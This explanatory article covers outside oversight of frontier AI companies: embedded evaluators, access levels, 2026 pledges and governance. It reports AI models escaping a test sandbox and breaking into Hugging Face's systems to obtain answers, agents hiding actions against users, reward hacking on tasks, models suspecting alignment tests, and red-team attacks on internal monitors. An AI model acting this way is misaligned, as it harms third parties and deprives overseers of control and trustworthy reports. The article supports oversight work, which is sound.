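# Outside oversight of AI companies through viewing access and governance review

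## What outside reviewers can be shown, and who governs AI companies

Outside oversight of AI companies means that people who do not answer to a developer's management examine its models, records and decisions. A handful of firms, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, train the most capable AI systems, and most of the evidence about how those systems behave is on the firms' computers. For years outsiders saw little beyond models that were about to be released. In autumn 2026 two of the firms gave outsiders more access. Anthropic began giving a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, access close to an employee's, as Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations as its first embedded assessors.

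Ownership is another route to oversight. A charity controls OpenAI, and the charity's board has a duty to a public mission. People disagree about which route to trust. Some want evaluators working inside the companies, some think narrower access on the company's terms is enough, others want auditors and supervisors backed by law, and others look to the charity's board.

### Did the model learn it in training?

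In July 2026, several OpenAI models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research prototype, escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The models were taking a cybersecurity test and broke in to get the answers. OpenAI said it would work with METR on an outside assessment of what the models had done. A reviewer working on that assessment might have to determine whether training taught the models to do this.

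Talking to the finished model would reveal little about why it cheated. A model may cheat because a training task rewarded cheating or because the test put it in an unfamiliar situation, and the two can look the same in conversation. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises METR's published list of what an investigation into the cause would need. The reviewer should be able to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour, read complete transcripts, and interview staff. The reviewer should also be able to run classifiers over the training data (here, a language model instructed to read and label each item) to count how often something similar happened during training. Ablations, which are experiments that remove part of the training data to see whether the behaviour goes away, would be better still. METR thinks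 a full investigation could take weeks or months.

### The records a model leaves behind

A model starts as a network that predicts text. In post-training, the developer turns it into an assistant or an agent, partly by having it imitate worked examples (supervised fine-tuning) and partly by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. A reviewer could look at saved copies of the model from successive stages (checkpoints), the example datasets, the task environments and their graders, and transcripts of the attempts. The transcripts often include the chain of thought, which is the reasoning text a model produces before it acts.

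*We need 3rd party training run assessments*, a 2026 post from the evaluator Apollo Research, explains what reviewers can learn from checkpoints, training attempts and datasets. An early checkpoint may reason openly about gaming its training, while the final one no longer does so openly. But testing a checkpoint only shows how it behaves on the tester's questions. To learn whether misbehaviour earned reward, the reviewer has to read the training attempts. The datasets help the reviewer distinguish a local fault, such as one bad batch of examples, from a pressure spread across hundreds of environments.

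The post also calls for a log of what the developer changed during the run and why. If staff see alarming reasoning and add examples of nicer-looking reasoning, and do this often enough, they come close to training the model to hide the warning sign. Each fix can be sensible on its own, so only the log would show the pattern. The post's author is very uncertain how much easier it is to catch a scheming model (one that covertly pursues its own goals) during training than afterwards. Nobody has yet seen such a model emerge in real use, so there is no known case to calibrate the method on.

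Internal testing produces scores, descriptions of the tests, the transcripts behind the scores, and safety cases, which are written arguments that a model is safe enough for some use. Scores alone can mislead. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that full transcripts can reveal whether a low score on a dangerous skill reflects a real limit or a badly run test. Transcripts can also help a reader judge whether a model behaved well only because it had noticed the test.

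The company then uses the model for its own coding and research, sometimes long before releasing it to the public. This stage produces session transcripts, alerts from the automated monitors that watch those sessions, incident files, and staff messages about it. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR use their most capable internal models and read raw chains of thought. The report documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder, and in some of them the agents tried to hide what they had done. Alerts and incident files also show what a company knew and when. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI took at least a week after the first misbehaviour to realise that its own models were responsible.

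Staff messages are harder to access. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, objected that none of OpenAI's new assessors could read its internal Slack, where employees message each other. Interviews partly make up for this, because employees can tell a reviewer what to ask about. Von Arx said, "They help you find your blind spots."

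A company's decision about releasing a model produces memos, sign-offs, and often a risk report, which is the company's own written argument about how dangerous its models are and why. When METR reviewed a pilot report of this kind from Anthropic in 2025, the company supplied existing internal documents, written answers to METR's questions, and interviews with key employees. The answers and interviews are not really records, because they were produced at the reviewer's request.

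### Seeing, testing and stopping

In computing, a "read-only" file is one that a user can open but not change. Applied to oversight, the term covers the right to look at records, systems or meetings. It does not specify whether the reviewer may run the model, or whether anyone must act on the reviewer's findings.

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes a review that consisted almost entirely of viewing. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of models that anyone can download and modify, it trained versions to be as dangerous as it could make them in fields such as biology and hacking, to estimate the worst a malicious user might manage. Few outsiders own the infrastructure needed to repeat that work, so OpenAI spent several weeks showing reviewers its methods and the models' outputs and collecting their recommendations. The reviewers could criticise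 the experiment but had no way to run a different one. OpenAI adopted some of their recommendations and published its reasons for rejecting the rest.

Testing lets outsiders ask questions the company never asked. METR reported in October 2026 that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents, and had found a number of new vulnerabilities. Reading OpenAI's records would not have revealed them unless someone at the company had already written them down. The line between viewing and testing can blur, though. A reviewer who runs a classifier over stored training transcripts is using a model to read them, but this still counts as viewing because the reviewer does not query the model under review.

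Most real arrangements combine the two. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the terms of the nonprofit research lab's six weeks at OpenAI, starting in early December 2026. Its staff may read selected internal evaluations, many transcripts, and safety-case documents. They may also run some of their own tests on a handful of models, including at least one that is internal-only. They can request further access, which OpenAI may grant or refuse.

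None of these arrangements gives outside reviewers the power to hold back a release or halt a training run. Only the company's management, a board above it, or a government with a law to apply can do that. If an agreement between a company and an evaluator does include a power to stop something, the company may hold it rather than the evaluator. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed their review or cut any part of it, though it cut nothing.

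### Steps of access

How much access a reviewer needs depends on the question. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US Commerce Department agency, made this point in *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024). A researcher checking an application for unlawful discrimination may need only a record of its inputs and outputs. One commenter told the agency that an auditor judging what a thief could do with a stolen model needs roughly the access the thief would have.

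The lowest level of access covers what anyone can read, namely published risk reports and the system cards that companies issue with new models. At the next level, reviewers see a private document. Jurkovic and colleagues worked solely from Anthropic's internal risk report and called the result relatively lightweight. At the level above that, reviewers see documents and can also ask questions.

For the steps that involve handling the model, the most careful taxonomy is the one Charnock and colleagues published in January 2026. It separates three aspects of access that are often lumped together: what an evaluator may do with the model, what the company discloses about it, and how long the evaluator has. Model access ranges from black-box (sending prompts and reading the responses) through grey-box (some view of the internals) to white-box (a full view of the internals and the ability to alter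 them). The taxonomy then combines these three aspects into three access levels.

| Level | Access to the model | Information from the company | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Prompts and answers, including chains of thought; training checkpoints; a version without harmlessness training; safety filters on or off | System prompt; topics included in and excluded from training data; statements about internal test results; safeguards and how well they perform | At least 20 business days |
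| AL2 | Adds fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data, control over how the model picks its words, the probability it gave each word, and the safety filters' responses | Adds how the company ran its tests, and how it configures the model's tools and settings | At least 20 business days |
| AL3 | Adds full access to the network's internal states and training signals, fine-tuning toward any objective, and direct access to the filters | Adds a detailed breakdown of the training data, full internal reports and transcripts, safety datasets, and rules on staff access | More than 20 business days |

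Charnock and colleagues expect evaluators with the first level of access to catch only the obvious problems. The second level (AL2) adds fine-tuning, which can bring out abilities that a model does not display when asked, and word probabilities, which give a steadier estimate of performance from fewer trials. The third lets evaluators search the model's internal workings for signs of sandbagging, meaning deliberate underperformance on a test. Each level also gives evaluators more information that could leak. Word probabilities alone can help an outsider work out a model's size and design. Charnock and colleagues think safeguards used in other industries can contain most of this risk, and they call AL2 clearly within reach for the leading companies.

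The levels are meant to match three standards in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which calls for "appropriate" access without defining it. The match is the authors' own interpretation, and they relied on public information about what companies provide, so actual practice may have been better or worse than they could tell. Outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week, which is less time than even AL1 calls for. The authors also found that, as of January 2026, no outside evaluator had tried white-box access on a closed commercial model.

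More of one kind of access does not make up for a lack of another. For example, a backdoor, a hidden trigger that switches a model into different behaviour, is very hard to find by sending prompts, even for someone who has the entire training dataset. A reviewer with read-only access could therefore see every document the company has and still miss a fault that shows only when someone works on the network itself.

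The taxonomy deals with tests for dangerous capabilities, so it covers the model in detail and the company very little. None of its levels includes monitoring alerts, incident files, staff messages or interviews. The arrangements of late 2026 mainly extend access to this kind of company information. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes scoped access, which is limited to the material agreed for a defined question. In the pilot, six people will spend four months inside OpenAI studying whether models try to subvert their own alignment or the controls on them, in training, in evaluations and in internal use. The highest level so far is employee-like access of the sort Anthropic has given METR. It lets a reviewer learn more about the company, but an evaluator could have it without any access to the network's internals.

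### Who might do the overseeing

Nonprofit evaluators such as METR and Transluce have specialist staff and gain access by agreement with the company. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR takes no payment for its evaluations, though companies give it access and free use of their models. Commercial auditors sell review as a service. In finance, they give their opinion at a stated level of assurance. The consulting firm Accenture already works with Anthropic as an evaluator.

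Government examiners can have legal powers to demand records. The usual comparison is with banking; one commenter gave NTIA the example of the New York Federal Reserve, which embeds a team in every major bank in the city. Board committees are groups of directors who oversee management from within the company. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, for example, will receive Transluce's complete, unredacted findings. Attorneys general, the chief legal officers of US states, have a role because they supervise charities and can go to court when a charity's assets are no longer used for its purpose.

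That last power matters only where a charity is involved, which depends on the company's legal form. Directors of an ordinary American company owe their duties to the company and its shareholders. A nonprofit parent is a charity that controls a company, usually through the power to appoint its directors. The charity has no shareholders, and its board owes its duty to the charitable purpose. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose as well as shareholders' interests, but need not put that purpose first. In Delaware, where many large American companies incorporate, only shareholders with a minimum stake can sue over how directors strike that balance, so the members of the public whom the purpose is meant to benefit cannot. OpenAI combines the two forms, with a charity in control of a public benefit corporation. Anthropic is a public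 benefit corporation with no charity above it.

### Outside testing before 2025

METR began as ARC Evals, a project of the Alignment Research Center, and became a separate nonprofit in December 2023. In the first half of that year, it tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude before release. People soon began calling this auditing, so in 2024 METR published *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* to explain that it had not audited anything. The work was an informal pilot under a non-disclosure agreement. METR had no right or responsibility to tell anyone outside the labs what it found, and no one had formally committed to letting the results affect release. METR's access was also inadequate. Its testers had early versions of GPT-4 but could not fine-tune them, and they never had the version OpenAI released, which was better in some of the areas that had limited the earlier ones.

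After that, the access seems to have stopped for a while. *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, a 2024 post from the blog AI Lab Watch, reported that METR had apparently had no special access since those first tests, and its company-by-company list had "Currently nothing" against both Anthropic and OpenAI. METR's own list of evaluations supports this, with no entry between March 2023 and August 2024, when a report on OpenAI's GPT-4o appears. Two more reports made with company involvement followed that autumn. Governments had also started testing models, and Charnock and colleagues cite a joint pre-release test by the American and British AI safety institutes from 2024. During this period and for some time after it, evaluators typically had days to send prompts to a model over a remote connection.

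Testing before release assumes that the main risk falls on customers. METR's January 2025 post *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* compares it to crash-testing cars, but a model used inside the company that developed it can do harm before it has any customers. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), testing the final version shortly before release could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the trouble arose much earlier in development. METR published a summary of its pre-release evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that OpenAI identified, on June 26, 2026, and the break-in began on July 9. The other model was a research prototype with no release, so it had no pre-release stage at which to be tested.

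## The case for evaluators working inside the company

Anthropic argues that an AI company can publish only some of the evidence the public would need to trust its product. Some of the rest would help people misuse its models, and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of its computing power and training methods. Anthropic therefore wants to show this material to a few outsiders, who would publish reasoned conclusions about the risks along with whatever evidence they can share.

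### Why supporters want more than testing

METR's evaluation of Claude Mythos 5, a new Anthropic model, shows how little an evaluator can learn from testing alone. In June 2026, METR ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks to find an upper limit on the difficulty it could handle, but did not find one (METR, 2026). The model solved some tasks that every public model METR had previously evaluated had failed. METR concluded that it would have to build more hard tasks before testing alone could establish a limit. It judged the model to be roughly on trend, and a small amount of extra evidence from Anthropic supported that judgment.

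By September, METR was relying mainly on what Anthropic told it. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) worked chiefly from Anthropic's scores on 212 benchmarks, its answers to a questionnaire, an interview with one employee, and background knowledge of earlier models. METR supplemented these with its own tests, for which it had ten business days of access. Anthropic could also review and edit METR's summary before METR signed off on it. An evaluator in this position already depends on inside information, but the company chooses what to share. Supporters of embedding want evaluators to be able to look for information inside the company themselves.

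Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes how evaluators inside the company could watch a model develop during training, follow decisions about how to build and deploy it, and talk directly to employees. Their presence during training would also answer Apollo Research's objection that testing just before release comes too late. METR says that events could move too fast for people to respond once a danger is obvious, so the world needs early warnings backed by evidence. It believes these warnings depend on visibility into AI development and on independent institutions able to analyse what they see.

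Supporters disagree about what evaluators should report. Much of the discussion in September 2026 was about verification, in which an outsider checks whether a company is keeping its promises. Cotra (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, thinks in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is too early for verification, because companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too imprecise to confirm or refute and there are no settled methods for measuring that risk. For instance, a company may report good scores on alignment benchmarks when its training has simply taught the models to game them. Cotra would rather have evaluators work like scientists, forming hypotheses about the risk, looking for evidence inside the company, and publishing as much of it as possible.

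Publication matters so much to Cotra because rival companies and outside scientists would read the results. Rival companies find it hard, socially and legally, to share details in private, so they mostly learn about each other's safety methods from public documents, which are seldom detailed enough to copy. Scientists outside the industry cannot contribute much to safety standards while the companies hold nearly all the information. These scientists also gain less from rapid progress than company staff do, and Cotra expects their involvement to produce standards that balance safety and speed very differently. Published evidence would also expose weak evaluators. If evaluators published only a verdict, a company could hire a friendly one and outsiders would struggle to tell.

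Cotra's argument is in some tension with Anthropic's. As a company has more to keep secret, a trusted outsider becomes more useful but can show less to anyone else. Cotra accepts that evaluators will never publish everything, but says METR's report on the Hugging Face break-in came fairly close. The report explained its methods in an appendix and left out the prompts and code. Cotra thinks a careful reader could interpret its findings about as well as she could. That may be harder to repeat when the evidence is about how a company improves its models, which is what its competitors most want to know.

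### The pledges of September 2026

At the start of the summer, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, portrayed political institutions as very slow in his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. The essay called for a law requiring qualified third parties to test AI models, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. The tests would cover cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other dangers. A government agency could block or withdraw a model that posed an unacceptable risk, under a system modeled on American aircraft inspection.

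In September, Amodei's essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" proposed that every frontier AI company (one developing the most capable models) give a team of outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. The evaluators would check whether the company followed its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of training processes as well as finished models. Anthropic committed to this at once, without waiting for its competitors, and needed no law to do so. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes the pledge but rejects the idea that METR could provide such a check.

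Several leading researchers and executives had come to believe that the industry should slow down, and both OpenAI and Anthropic had reported slowing some of their training to improve safety. A company that slows down will worry about whether its rivals are doing the same, and it cannot confirm this from their public statements. Amodei called embedded evaluators "the key step for verifiability of any pacing commitments". Verifying such commitments is a different purpose from informing the public, and it only works if several companies take part.

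Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said OpenAI would do the same, according to 春夏冬's article *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026) in a Japanese online newspaper. OpenAI's first pilots, announced in November, gave evaluators scoped access.

On September 29, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). According to the fullest report of the accord's wording, Mascellino's (2026) *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have internal controls to monitor the models' capabilities and alignment, and an internal team to check that the controls work. An independent external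 auditor or evaluator should also assess the controls. An independent board committee should receive all of their reports and make sure the company fixes the problems they identify.

The Accord covers more companies than Amodei's pledge but commits them to less. Mascellino's account mentions no requirement for the outside evaluator to work inside the company or to publish anything. The evaluator's report goes to the board committee, so a company could meet the commitment without the public learning the findings. The Accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump told reporters that it was morally binding and that AI firms should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The companies did agree to meet regularly to develop standards, and the text says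 it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the Accord does not define who may carry out an assessment or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm that had helped design a company's safety controls could be hired to judge them, or could agree to a scope so narrow that the main risks fell outside it. Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI assessments and would benefit from stricter rules about who may do them, but the Accord does leave open who counts as independent. Two developers could therefore both honour it with reviews of very different quality.

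### What Anthropic agreed with METR

Anthropic announced on October 15 that METR's team had begun to receive access. 春夏冬 describes the terms in detail. Six METR employees have company hardware, a place to work, and the use of internal tools and systems, with roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. Anthropic also encourages its staff to talk to the six as they would to a colleague working on alignment risk. These conversations may matter as much as access to the systems, since an outsider often doesn't know a document exists until somebody mentions it.

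Anthropic withholds a few categories of information from the six evaluators, which it defined in advance. Its examples are customer data, information covered by legal privilege (confidential dealings between a company and its lawyers), and model architecture (the internal design of the networks). Without customer data, the six will probably learn more about how Claude behaves inside Anthropic than among its users. The privilege exclusion could matter after a serious incident, when some of the frankest discussion may take place with lawyers.

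Anthropic says it excludes architecture because evaluators, like bank examiners, also work with other companies and could accidentally leak it. Such a leak would be especially damaging, and architecture usually matters little to a risk assessment. Where it is highly relevant, Anthropic says it will share it after explicit internal approval. This reasoning seems sound for most questions METR is likely to ask, but not all. For example, if a new design let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down, monitors that read the chain of thought would catch less. An evaluator who knew nothing about the design might not know to ask for the exception.

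The six evaluators work under enforceable contracts, and METR must keep their work confidential from its other employees, including researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects. This protects the secrets of Anthropic and its customers and partners, but it also limits whom the evaluators can ask for help. METR's website lists about 25 technical staff below its leadership, and the evaluators cannot discuss confidential problems with most of them.

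METR may publish its analysis of Anthropic's level of risk, of incidents, and of how the safeguards are working. Anthropic cannot veto publication, as it could under the terms of METR's earlier work for the company. Five days after the new arrangement was announced, Jurkovic and colleagues published a review under the old terms. They had agreed to do that work before the new arrangement and said they expected different terms in future.

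Anthropic can require METR to remove information in categories set in advance, such as a direct reproduction of confidential intellectual property. Anthropic also has the final say on what belongs in those categories. METR has the right to state publicly what access and information it received. If Anthropic read a category too broadly, METR could not restore the text, but it could tell readers that the evidence was incomplete.

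METR soon had to use this kind of protection. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes a redaction right that covers "any non-public information", which is broader than a list of categories would suggest. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and noted that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

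Readers of that assessment know that evidence is missing and roughly what kind it is, but they cannot check how METR interpreted it. METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust its judgement, which Cotra had hoped they would not need to do. The assessment is still more informative than publishing nothing, and more independent than a company's account of itself, but it supports the argument for trusted outsiders better than the argument for open science.

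### Three tiers of evaluator

Anthropic sorts its evaluators into three tiers by how much they may see and how freely they may publish. METR has the most generous terms.

| Tier | Information given | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only what a narrowly scoped study needs; Anthropic decides what that is | With Anthropic's approval |
| 2 | More than in tier 1 | Without approval; Anthropic can require the removal of information in specified categories, and the evaluator can publish its opinion on whether the removals were justified |
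| 3 (METR) | Employee-like access, including a view from inside of training and of safeguards in operation | Equivalent to tier 2 |

Publication rights change most between tiers 1 and 2. A tier 2 evaluator sees less than METR does but can publicly call a redaction unjustified, which gives Anthropic some reason to redact sparingly. Tier 3 adds information but no further freedom to publish. Anthropic hopes eventually to have several tier 3 evaluators, each publishing its own analysis of the company's risks and important decisions. Readers could then compare the evaluators' judgements, which would help most where the evidence has to stay secret.

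Anthropic has also listed what it thinks good evaluators need, including expertise (with an understanding of how evaluations go wrong), enough access to assess the risks properly, and freedom to publish what they observe. Tier 1 does not meet the last requirement, because Anthropic has to approve publication.

Anthropic's other partnerships are all at an early stage, and give reviewers less information and narrower publishing rights than METR has. SecureBio, a biosecurity research group, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. It has already published a trial review of the equivalent section of the February report. For that trial, Anthropic gave SecureBio the unredacted report and 110 pages of additional material, and answered more than 70 follow-up questions over two months. That is a lot for a reviewer working outside the company,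 although Anthropic kept a veto and the right to redact. Anthropic says it will consider broader access for SecureBio after the current review.

Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead Accenture's work, which includes evaluating models, attacking them to find weaknesses, assessing their alignment, and testing their safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build up this kind of work. Anthropic is also in early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

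Anthropic pays for Accenture's work directly. Stanciuc (2026) noted in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that the company announced the payment and said in the same statement that the system should not work this way. Anthropic would prefer the money to come from a pooled fund or from government in the long run, but neither source exists yet. Anthropic defines an independent evaluator as one that holds no shares in the company it evaluates and does not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is a large firm with many other clients, so the contract may not make it dependent on Anthropic, but the payment is hard to reconcile with the spirit of the definition.

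Anthropic is discussing trials of embedded evaluation in which METR and other nonprofits would cover their own costs. METR can afford to consider this because it raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, according to its *Updates*. It is funded mainly by donations, and it refuses any made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. Few other evaluators are likely to have that much money, so self-funding will keep the number of embedded nonprofits small unless someone sets up a pooled fund.

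### What METR asks of companies

Anthropic's terms describe what one company will allow. METR's own proposal, *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* (October 2026), identifies the questions the public most needs evidence about and explains how developers could work with METR to answer them. The questions concern AI systems that developers use internally.

To assess alignment, METR would analyse the company's internal incidents and consider whether training might be suppressing evidence of worse misalignment. The number of incidents could fall after a round of training only because the training hid the warning signs, so an evaluator would need the training records as well as the incident files.

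On control, METR would ask whether the company's own AI agents could do serious harm without anyone catching them. It would assume that an agent might want to misbehave and examine whether the defences would hold. METR has already done some work of this kind. In March 2026, it published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its staff attacked part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. In October, METR warned that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and recommended that companies protect their logging and monitoring tools as critical security infrastructure.

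Evaluators also need to know how much AI is speeding up the company's own progress, partly to judge how long their other findings will hold. Cotra thinks it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even a few months ahead, because AI systems might suddenly start improving their successors very quickly. If that happened, a reassuring report on this year's agents would be weak evidence about next year's.

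No law requires a company to accept METR's proposal, and one that accepts can still withhold information, as Anthropic does with architecture and much of the evidence on acceleration. Under its approach to transparency, METR keeps the right to disclose whether the company redacted anything and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. METR also says it will disclose any conflicts of interest it cannot resolve.

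METR has been cautious about how much voluntary work like this should reassure the public. In 2024, it wrote in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* that it had not meant to claim to be "providing meaningful oversight or accountability". Its access is far better now but still depends on the company's permission. Cotra adds that no company has yet made public safety claims that cover all the important questions about loss of control, so even a review that confirmed every claim would leave some of the risk unexamined. Anthropic says that embedded evaluators make its accountability easier to verify and that it remains responsible for the safety of its models.

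## The case for limited access on the company's terms

OpenAI also lets evaluators work inside the company, but it agrees on a question with each of them and decides what material they need to answer it. A company might have good reasons to prefer this. Outsiders can leak its secrets or lose them to thieves, and the industry has no accepted way of running an embedded evaluation. A narrow question is also easier to answer properly than a general one about whether the company is safe.

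### Outsiders as a security risk

Some of the best evidence on leaks comes from METR itself. In August, METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents from earlier in the year. They happened even though METR had outside certification for its security controls and kept its most sensitive information behind internal barriers.

In March, a METR researcher was running AI agents on a personal cloud server, using an app written largely by AI. A flaw in the app switched off its login check without warning and left the server open to the internet for several days. An attacker found it and asked one of the agents for its API key, the credential that lets software use a model on someone's account. Over three weeks, the attacker used about $600,000 worth of model credits that the developer had given METR for free. METR was slow to notice because its evaluations routinely use models heavily, and nobody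 could set a spending limit on that kind of key. The key worked only for public models, so the attacker obtained no secrets.

The second incident came closer to a loss that would matter to a developer. In early May, METR received a tip that hackers were targeting it, apparently for money and possibly to gain access to frontier models. They used AI agents to search for weaknesses and tried to trick staff into revealing their logins. Around the same time, METR had accidentally made a database of unpublished results reachable through its public transcript viewer. The database was meant to hold only results from public models, but it also contained some output from sensitive ones. METR took this route offline early in the attack and restored it a few days later without noticing the bug, which an independent security researcher then found and reported. The hackers had probed the same route in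 passing, but METR found no sign that they discovered the bug or took anything.

METR calls both incidents near-misses. It has since hired a security lead and moved its public applications onto separate infrastructure. As far as METR knows, nobody reached its most sensitive category of data, which covers information such as model architecture, training processes and release dates. Still, these were ordinary mistakes, and one exposed data that METR meant to keep behind a barrier. A developer could reasonably wonder how a smaller or less careful evaluator would have done.

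However, both failures happened on servers that METR or its staff ran. An evaluator who reads records on the company's computers, in the company's offices, does not need to keep copies elsewhere. METR's experience is therefore a good argument for making evaluators work on site, but a much weaker one for restricting what they read there.

Anthropic withholds its model architecture because an evaluator might accidentally pass one developer's secrets to another, which on-site work does not prevent. METR's main defence is to limit who knows what. Its confidentiality policy, which METR (2026) described in February, sorts information into six levels, from public to siloed within the organisation. Anthropic relies on a similar separation for METR's six embedded staff. Showing each evaluator only what one question requires reduces the risk further, and this seems to be the best security argument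 for scoped access.

Outside testers can also lose control of the model. OpenAI (2026) reported in August that two testing partners had identified incidents in which models went beyond the intended boundaries of a cybersecurity test. Such tests sometimes use a model with lowered safeguards to measure its capabilities, so a mistake in the set-up can allow a model more dangerous than the public version to act outside the test. Testing in-house does not guarantee safety either, as the Hugging Face break-in showed.

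### What a narrow question can achieve

In *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026), OpenAI argued that evaluators should state exactly what claim a test supports and give evidence that the result is valid. A test might measure the most a model can do, how well its safeguards resist attack, or how it compares with another model, and each needs a different set-up. For example, giving two models the same simple tools makes the comparison fair but may understate what either could do with better ones. Results also depend on how much computing is used. In one cybersecurity test by the UK's AI Security Institute, letting a model process and produce ten times as much text improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising when the test stopped.

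OpenAI gives two examples of careful work on a limited question. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete software tasks that take a person about 13 hours. When people reviewed the successful attempts, they found that the model had sometimes exploited a flaw in the task instead of doing it. Leaving those attempts out reduced the estimate to about 6 hours. Apollo Research tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately underperform if it had reason to think that high scores could block its deployment. The model still answered correctly, but in 52% of samples its reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it suspected an alignment test, compared with none in the comparison condition. Apollo could therefore report the reassuring result and a reason to doubt it.

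Both evaluators needed the model, a well-designed test and the model's reasoning for this, not free access to OpenAI's offices. OpenAI says both have been able to use the model's reasoning in its evaluations since GPT-5. Results like these are good evidence that limited access can work when everyone knows beforehand what would count as an answer.

Misalignment is harder to fit into this scheme. An evaluator looking for unintended behaviour may not know which records matter until they have read many of them. OpenAI's playbook leaves open how outsiders should evaluate a model's tendency to misbehave, and says more work is needed. Most of the November pilots are about this tendency, so OpenAI is using narrow scopes in the area where it has the least evidence from experience that narrow scopes are enough.

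The lack of standards is a reason to start small. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, from September, called for common measurements and incident reporting protocols. Nobody has yet shown how many evaluators a company can host, or how to settle a dispute over a redaction. A company can correct a six-week pilot more easily than a permanent arrangement, and it should learn more from four pilots on different terms than from one. But Anthropic faced the same lack of standards in August and still gave METR much wider access.

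### What OpenAI wanted from evaluators in September

OpenAI published its priorities and principles for outside assessors on September 22. The document is based on two definitions, as Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. A safety claim is a specific statement about a model that can be tested with evidence. It should make clear its assumptions and the risks and circumstances it applies to. A safety case combines such claims into one argument and must state the uncertainties and any remaining risk.

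These definitions partly answer Cotra's complaint that companies' claims about loss of control are too vague for anyone to confirm or refute. An evaluator could check, for example, a claim that models made no attempt to disable monitoring during a given month of internal use. But the company still writes the claims, so an evaluator who only checks them could miss a danger that the company never thought to mention.

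OpenAI's first priority is independent assessment of the safety cases, covering training, evaluation, internal use and release. It wants several evaluators to assess different parts according to their expertise. They would check whether the evidence is sound and whether staff followed the conditions in the safety case. They would also check whether training rewards deception, getting around restrictions, or reward hacking (scoring well by a shortcut the developer did not intend).

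OpenAI also wants outsiders to test its safeguards, using what it calls grey-box access. The testers would try to bypass the safeguards with prompts known as jailbreaks, and check whether a model could still give someone significant help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. OpenAI also wants authorised tests, under realistic conditions, of how agents behave when they encounter access controls and sandboxes.

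Under the principles, developers get time to fix problems before an evaluator publishes them, and may request redactions. OpenAI also wrote that access should let assessors "challenge our assumptions, identify risks we may have missed" and reach their own conclusions. Scoped access makes that standard hard to meet, because an evaluator can't easily find a missed risk in material that the company left out as irrelevant.

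### The six protocols

In November, OpenAI set out six protocols for embedded assessments, and the evaluators' own announcements give many of the practical terms.

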